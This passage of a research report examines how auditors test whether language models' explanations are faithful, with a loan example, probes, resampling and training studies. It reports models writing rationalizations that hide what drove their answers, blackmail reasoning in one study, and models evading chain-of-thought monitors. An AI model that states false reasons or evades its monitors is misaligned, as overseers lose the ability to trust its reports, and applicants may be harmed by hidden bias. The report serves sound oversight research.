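The method cannot test explanations written after the answer, because true and false ones would both score zero. An auditor could measure how one sentence of the explanation affects the next, but that would show how the model composes explanations, not why it rejected the applicant.

### When the test changes the reasoning

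Resampling replaces a sentence with another that the model might have written at that point. Many earlier experiments instead inserted sentences written by hand or taken from other responses. *Thought Branches* compared these approaches by adding expressions of doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts to the blackmail reasoning. Most of the handwritten and borrowed sentences had almost no effect, while resampled ones sometimes eliminated blackmail. The advantage did not fully extend to mathematics, where 32% of resampled insertions had no visible effect on the next few lines, compared with 9% of handwritten ones.

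Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that testing a reasoning step can change the role it plays. The Brown University researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers. They put the reasoning into a standard form, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541", and made 256 versions with different numbers. Then they changed one number in the reasoning, such as the second 511 to 611. If the model relied on that number, it should write 641 next. Across the steps they tested, the model followed the change 39.3% of the time on average.

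The result could mean that the model doesn't use most of the sums it writes. But the edit also creates an obvious contradiction by putting 611 next to 511. The model followed the change 21.1% of the time when the researchers changed only the second 511, and every time when they changed both copies to keep the text consistent.

They tested this explanation by controlling the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They recorded attention patterns from unedited sums and imposed them on the edited ones. The model then followed the changed number 73.3% of the time, compared with 14.7% when the patterns came from other edited sums. The edit seems to shift the model's attention away from a number it would normally use.

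Imposing an attention pattern is artificial, and it might force the model to use a number it would otherwise treat as one source among several. The experiment also covers only one simple task, which the model may be able to do without written steps. Even so, it gives good reason to doubt that an edit's failure to change the answer shows the model didn't use that step in the original run.

The researchers hand-labelled 60 responses in which the model continued freely after an edit. It openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In the other 23.3%, it added an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer, or worked with the error and then stated the correct total. These responses look like justifications of an answer the model already had. The open corrections are ambiguous, because the model might have spotted a bad sum or noticed that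 the text was leading to the wrong total.

Resampling avoids the most obvious part of this problem. The model writes the new sentence itself and regenerates everything after it, so no contradictory number remains for it to detect. However, the new text may still reach its answer in a different way. Kang and colleagues point out that an intervention can change the whole course of the reasoning, so the new reasoning may not reveal how the original worked.

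### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

Researchers can also look for a decision inside the model before it writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They recorded each model's internal activity at the last token before its reasoning and trained a simple probe on it to predict the final yes-or-no answer.

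| Task | AUROC across the five models |
| --- | --- |
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is a social interaction acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does a conclusion follow from its premises? | 0.688–0.878 |

The probes did worst on the logic task, where written reasoning helped most overall. Written reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on logic, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. When a model can answer without writing out its reasoning, its answer is easier to predict from its initial state.

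Even when a probe can predict a model's usual answer from its initial state, different reasoning can still change that answer. On the anachronism task, Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with a misleading version, and every model changed more than half of its answers.

To test for a causal role, they pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer while the models wrote. This changed answers more often than equally strong pushes in random directions. Some models then invented support for the new answer, such as claiming that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. But the push continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have partly affected the answer directly. The method had little success on the one reasoning model they tried.

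Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a software tool. Before the first word of reasoning, probes predicted that choice with an AUROC above 0.90 in every test. At the strongest settings, steering reversed 11% to 79% of the decisions. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available adjusted the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it could not play the song. After steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

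A probe could score highly even if the model has not yet reached a decision, because whether a tool suits a request is often clear from the prompt. The probe could be detecting a mismatch between the two that the model will later reason about. The steering results are better evidence of an early influence on the decision.

On other tasks, the answer forms later. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), two Qwen 2.5 models worked through grade-school mathematics problems. When stopped after the first step, they had the right answer to fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that decisions in its task also formed late in the reasoning. It adds that a probe applied at the end may simply pick up information from the explanation the model has just written.

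Probes used partway through the reasoning can also detect the model's next word rather than a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong candidate on a synthetic reasoning task. The probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B answered general knowledge questions, although the two experiments also used different kinds of probe. This problem matters less for probes applied before the reasoning starts, when the model is not about to name an answer.

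Even a perfect early probe would identify only the verdict, not the reasons for it. If it predicts "reject" before the model has written a word, the model may have based that verdict on the applicant's debt or on her neighbourhood. An explanation that cites her debt would be accurate if the model relied on debt, but a rationalization if it relied on her neighbourhood.

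## Sample sizes, error rates and consistency training in an audit

An auditor who resamples explanations must decide how many replies to draw and how much disagreement should count as a warning. The number of replies limits what she can claim about any one applicant, and the threshold determines how many of her warnings are false.

### What a given number of samples can show

Suppose a fraction p of a model's explanations mention the applicant's neighbourhood. The chance that none of n independent samples mentions it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

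| How often the model gives the reason | Missed by 5 samples | Missed by 10 samples | Missed by 30 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |

Five samples will usually miss a reason that appears 10% of the time, and ten will miss it about a third of the time. The auditor needs 29 samples to bring the risk of missing it below 5%, or 299 if the reason appears 1% of the time.

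The same formula limits what she can conclude from perfect agreement. If all n explanations cite debt, she can be 95% confident that the model gives other reasons less than 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of the time. The limit is 26% for ten samples, 10% for 30 and 3% for 100, so ten explanations that all cite debt are compatible with a model that gives some other reason in a quarter of its replies.

Disagreement scores are also imprecise. With the earlier probabilities of 60% for debt, 30% for credit history and 10% for time in the job, the true pairwise disagreement is 0.54. An estimate from ten samples has a standard error of 0.13, which falls to 0.07 with 30 samples and 0.04 with 100. Unlike pairwise disagreement, entropy is also biased in small samples. With ten samples, its estimate is roughly 0.1 nats too low on average, because rare reasons are often missing.

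This imprecision matters most near a threshold. Suppose the auditor flags any applicant whose ten explanations have a pairwise disagreement above 0.5. If an applicant's true disagreement is 0.54, the auditor will flag them 73% of the time. Two auditors who each draw ten new explanations for that applicant will reach different verdicts 39% of the time.

### How often a flag would be right

Even a precise score can produce mostly false alarms if unfaithful explanations are rare. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 10% of a lender's explanations are unfaithful, and a disagreement threshold flags 60% of those and 30% of the faithful ones. Out of 1,000 explanations, the auditor would get:

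| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfaithful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Faithful | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Only 60 of the 330 flags (18%) are right, and 40 of the 670 explanations without a flag (6%) are unfaithful. The flags are still useful for choosing which cases to investigate. If the auditor tested 330 randomly chosen explanations by changing the applications, she would expect 33 of them to be unfaithful, compared with 60 if she tested the flagged ones.

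A stricter threshold might flag 30% of the unfaithful explanations and 5% of the faithful ones. Then 40% of the flags would be correct, but the test would miss 70 unfaithful explanations instead of 40. For half of the flags to be correct at this base rate, the test would have to flag unfaithful explanations at nine times the rate of faithful ones.

The base rate of unfaithful explanations matters just as much, and a lender will rarely know it. In the expert-labelled collection that Angdembay and colleagues reanalysed, 340 of 1,303 chains of thought (26%) were unfaithful. At that rate, 41% of the chains flagged at the original threshold would be unfaithful. But those chains came from questions about logic, mathematics and biology, and the base rate for loan explanations may be very different.

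### Checking a threshold

An auditor can estimate the two flag rates only on cases where she already knows whether the explanation is faithful. To create unfaithful cases, she could add the branch manager's opinion to applications and keep those where it clearly changes the rejection rate. From these, she would select rejections whose explanations don't mention the manager. For faithful cases, she could use applications where lowering the debt reliably reverses the decision, changing other facts does not, and the explanation cites debt.

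Angdembay and colleagues built a collection of this kind, with 898 chains of thought where a hint had changed the answer and 2,379 genuine ones. In one pair, Llama 3.1 8B answered E to an algebra problem without a hint. When given a hint pointing to the right answer, B, it wrote a derivation of B that looked sound and never mentioned the hint. The labels depend on sampled answers, so some answers may have changed by chance.

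Probes trained on rationalizations written on request did not generalize to the expert labels, so a threshold that works on such rationalizations may also fail on real ones.

The auditor should next compare her score with simpler predictors on the same cases. The most important is whether the answer is wrong, which predicted the expert labels better than any of the purpose-built metrics. Length is another, because longer explanations have more room to differ. In Angdembay and colleagues' analysis, the number of steps alone had an AUROC of 0.575, about the same as the 0.569 for a measure that counted steps unsupported by the earlier text. When they divided that count by the number of steps, it did no better than chance among either correct or wrong answers, because it had mostly been measuring length.

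For a loan, "wrong" could mean that the decision breaks the lender's own written rules. The auditor would need applications with a clear correct outcome under those rules, and she should report results for correct and incorrect decisions separately. Across all four models in the expert-labelled collection, the count of unsupported steps had an AUROC of 0.622 on correct answers and 0.518 on wrong ones. A combined figure would hide that the count did little better than chance on wrong answers.

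Small validation sets leave a lot of uncertainty. If the auditor's test flags 60 of 100 unfaithful cases and 30 of 100 faithful ones, the 95% intervals for the two flag rates are about 50% to 70% and 21% to 39%. If 10% of the audited cases are unfaithful, the share of flags that are correct could range from 13% to 27%, using the worst and best ends of both intervals. Ten replies about one application count as one case, because they share whatever is unusual about that application.

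The labels need checking too. Angdembay and colleagues compared the collection's answer codes with the stored answers and found that the documentation had swapped the codes for correct and wrong answers. Anyone who relied on the documentation would have attributed the results for correct answers to wrong ones. It was corrected in July 2026.

### Verdicts that change when a detector is retrained

Many faithfulness detectors are trained models, so their verdicts can depend on randomness in training. To measure this effect, Mohammad and colleagues trained each of six detectors four times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. They also checked how often a detector's verdict changed after an edit that should not matter, such as paraphrasing or translating the reasoning. Each new seed in this study meant retraining the detector, not drawing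 a new sample from the model under audit.

They report that over 80% of the instability came from random seeds and the rest from the edits. Their own table supports that figure for only one detector:

| Detector | Verdicts that changed | Part due to seeds | Seeds' share | Verdicts that changed after averaging four seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution consistency | 0.282 | 0.232 | 82% | 0.241 |
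| Cue mentions | 0.310 | 0.093 | 30% | not given |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.280 | 0.084 | 30% | 0.238 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.250 | 0.075 | 30% | 0.214 |
| Instance-level classifier | 0.270 | 0.081 | 30% | 0.229 |
| SIFT, their own detector | 0.102 | 0.028 | 27% | 0.078 |

For four detectors, new seeds account for exactly 30% of the verdict changes, which would be a surprising coincidence if each share had been measured separately. There are also almost no cases where both a new seed and an edit changed the verdict. For the cue-mention detector, this would happen in about 2% of cases if the two effects were independent, but the paper reports 0.04%. The overlap should be larger than 2%, because both seeds and edits should be more likely to change the verdict in borderline cases. The division between seeds and edits is therefore doubtful, although the detectors may well be unstable.

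Averaging the scores of four seeds reduced the rate of changed verdicts by 14% to 15% for three of the older detectors and for attribution consistency, and by 24% for SIFT. Averaging four independent scores halves the standard deviation of their noise, so it should roughly halve the changes that seeds cause. The results fit this well for the three detectors with a 30% share of seed-related changes. For attribution consistency, halving the seed-related changes would lower the rate by 0.116, but it fell by only 0.041, which is further reason to doubt that seeds cause 82% of its changes.

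Three of the five preregistered hypotheses failed:

- **Supported:** the older detectors lost at least 0.15 in AUROC on new subjects, models or languages. The losses were 0.16 to 0.28.
- **Failed:** edits alone would change at least 25% of verdicts. The highest estimate was 21.7%. The total rate, which includes seeds, did reach 25% for every detector except SIFT.
- **Supported:** different detectors would often disagree. Their agreement was a kappa of 0.38, but this came from only two detectors.
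- **Failed:** SIFT would beat the best older detector by at least 0.10 on a combined score for stability, sensitivity and coverage. It scored 0.72 against 0.67, and against 0.71 when the older detector averaged four seeds.
- **Failed:** SIFT would keep its certified error rate within 25% while judging at least 60% of cases. It could judge only about half.

The combined scores also need caution. The paper's formula multiplies by the share of cases judged, and with SIFT's reported values it gives about 0.40 instead of 0.72. The rates of changed verdicts are easier to interpret.

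Mohammad and colleagues also prove that a detector can rank cases well and still give unstable verdicts. Suppose an irrelevant edit moves each score up or down by a fixed amount, with equal probability. About half the cases within that distance of the threshold will cross it. If the scores follow a normal curve centred on the threshold and the edit moves them by half a standard deviation, at least 19% of verdicts change. AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks cases, so it does not show how many lie that close to the threshold.

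An auditor who resamples explanations can run the equivalent check by drawing a second full set of samples for some applicants and counting how many verdicts change. If she uses a language model to group the reasons, she should repeat the grouping too.

### Training that removes disagreement

A threshold can stop working when a developer trains the model to be consistent. Suppose the developer rewards the lender's model for giving the same reason every time. The model can earn that reward by always citing debt, whatever caused the rejection.

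In the invented audit, suppose this training cuts the flag rate to 5% for both faithful and unfaithful explanations, while 100 of the 1,000 explanations remain unfaithful. Agreement then no longer helps the auditor distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, and 10% of unflagged explanations are unfaithful, up from 6%. The audit would still appear to have improved, because the number of flags falls from 330 to 50.

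Whether real training has this effect depends on what it rewards. In *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 13B to give explanations that fit its answers to related questions. One language model took a question and explanation, such as "Can sparrows fly?" and "all birds can fly", and wrote follow-up questions such as "Can penguins fly?" Another answered them in line with the explanation, even if this meant saying that penguins can fly. The researchers then finetuned Llama on these examples.

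After consistency training, the model's answers to follow-up questions more often matched what a simulated user would expect from its explanation. The average match rate rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four training datasets and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others. On reworded versions of the same questions, the test closest to resampling, it rose from 73.7% to 77.1%, although it fell slightly on one dataset.

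Chen and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate property and did not measure it. Their score is still relevant to it, since a faithful explanation should help people predict a model's answers. But the simulated user never made predictions without the explanation, so some of the gain could have come from answers becoming easier to guess even without it. In one of their examples, training left the explanation almost unchanged but altered the answers to related questions so that they fit the explanation better.

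Consistency also rose more on correct answers (5.8% in relative terms) than on wrong ones (0.8%), and its correlation with correctness rose from 0.099 to 0.185. Inconsistency was therefore a slightly better sign of a wrong answer after this training, so an auditor would have even more reason to check how her score correlates with wrong answers.

### Training explanations to use the same words as the answer

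In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) rewarded a different kind of agreement. They estimated how much each word of a question contributed to the model's answer and to its explanation, then compared the two rankings. This resembles Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP but uses faster methods than SHAP. They sampled five explanations for each answer, keeping the answer fixed.

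The results help to explain why CC-SHAP hardly changed between runs. On one set of common-sense questions, the average cosine similarity for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.077 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.087 for the best. The rank correlation ranged more widely, from 0.05 to 0.32. Admoni and colleagues conclude that rank correlation better separates good explanations from bad, but much of the spread could be noise in the ranking of unimportant words. If a question had 50 words and the rankings were random, the rank correlations of the best and worst of five explanations would differ by about 0.33 on average.

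The models were trained to prefer the explanation with the highest rank correlation over the one with the lowest. On the same questions, the 8B model's average correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.206, and its accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.7%. The improvement carried over to new datasets but mostly not to other ways of estimating each word's contribution. For example, a model trained with LIME improved mainly when scored with LIME.

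Admoni and colleagues argue that the training did not exploit quirks of one method, because cosine similarity also improved. But both measures use the same LIME estimates, so they would share LIME's quirks. If explanations had become more faithful in general, the gains should have appeared under other methods too. Admoni and colleagues call the property self-consistency, and their results show that agreement improved by one definition. The training also includes no check that the explanation names the words that influenced the answer.

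### Training for faithfulness itself

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded a model according to whether its explanation reported a known influence. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and checked whether the answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says he wants to be helpful. If adding "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", the explanation should mention that word. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out. A model that always gave the same reason would not earn this reward consistently.

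They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and measured the correlation between influence and mention, the simpler of the two correlations that Siegel's group had developed. It was near zero before training. After training, it rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen for inserted words, and the paper gives 0.664 and 0.607 for user opinions. The paper reports the last two figures again for a separate experiment, in which the models learned only to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer, so one pair may be a copying error.

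In that separate experiment, the models could often identify the influence when asked about it directly, but still left it out of their explanations. A lender's model could therefore answer "Did the neighbourhood affect your decision?" correctly and still never mention the neighbourhood in its notices.

There are two main reasons for caution. Cheah and colleagues labelled insertions by whether they changed the original model's answers, and did not update the labels as training changed the model. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels. The paper also describes the final test inconsistently, as using the trained model's decisions in one passage and the original model's in another. If it used the original's, a high score would show that the explanations describe a model that is no longer in use.

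The skill also transferred poorly between kinds of influence. Llama trained on inserted words reached a correlation of only 0.178 on user opinions, though the same effect did not appear in the reverse direction or in Qwen. A model trained to disclose the effect of a branch manager's opinion might still fail to disclose the effect of a neighbourhood.

This method has the best evidence of improved faithfulness among the three, at least for the kinds of insertion used in training. None of the three studies tested whether disagreement between repeated samples still separated faithful from unfaithful explanations after training, so an auditor should revalidate her threshold after any such training.

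### What developers report

Developers publish safety tests in documents called system cards, and some of these tests cover related properties. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the GPT-6 Astra card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect what the model is doing. According to the card, it was lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning alone probably does not explain the drop.

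OpenAI adds that Astra-class models could evade its monitors, though this finding rests largely on tests that instructed them to do so. It saw no evidence that they hid reasoning within ordinary text. These tests do not measure whether a stated reason caused an answer or stays the same across samples. A monitor might detect a biased loan decision even when the explanation misstates its cause, for instance because the explanation applies different standards to two similar applicants.

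A correction added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Safeguards can change what a model writes, so an auditor should record which configuration she sampled and recheck her threshold before applying it to the other.
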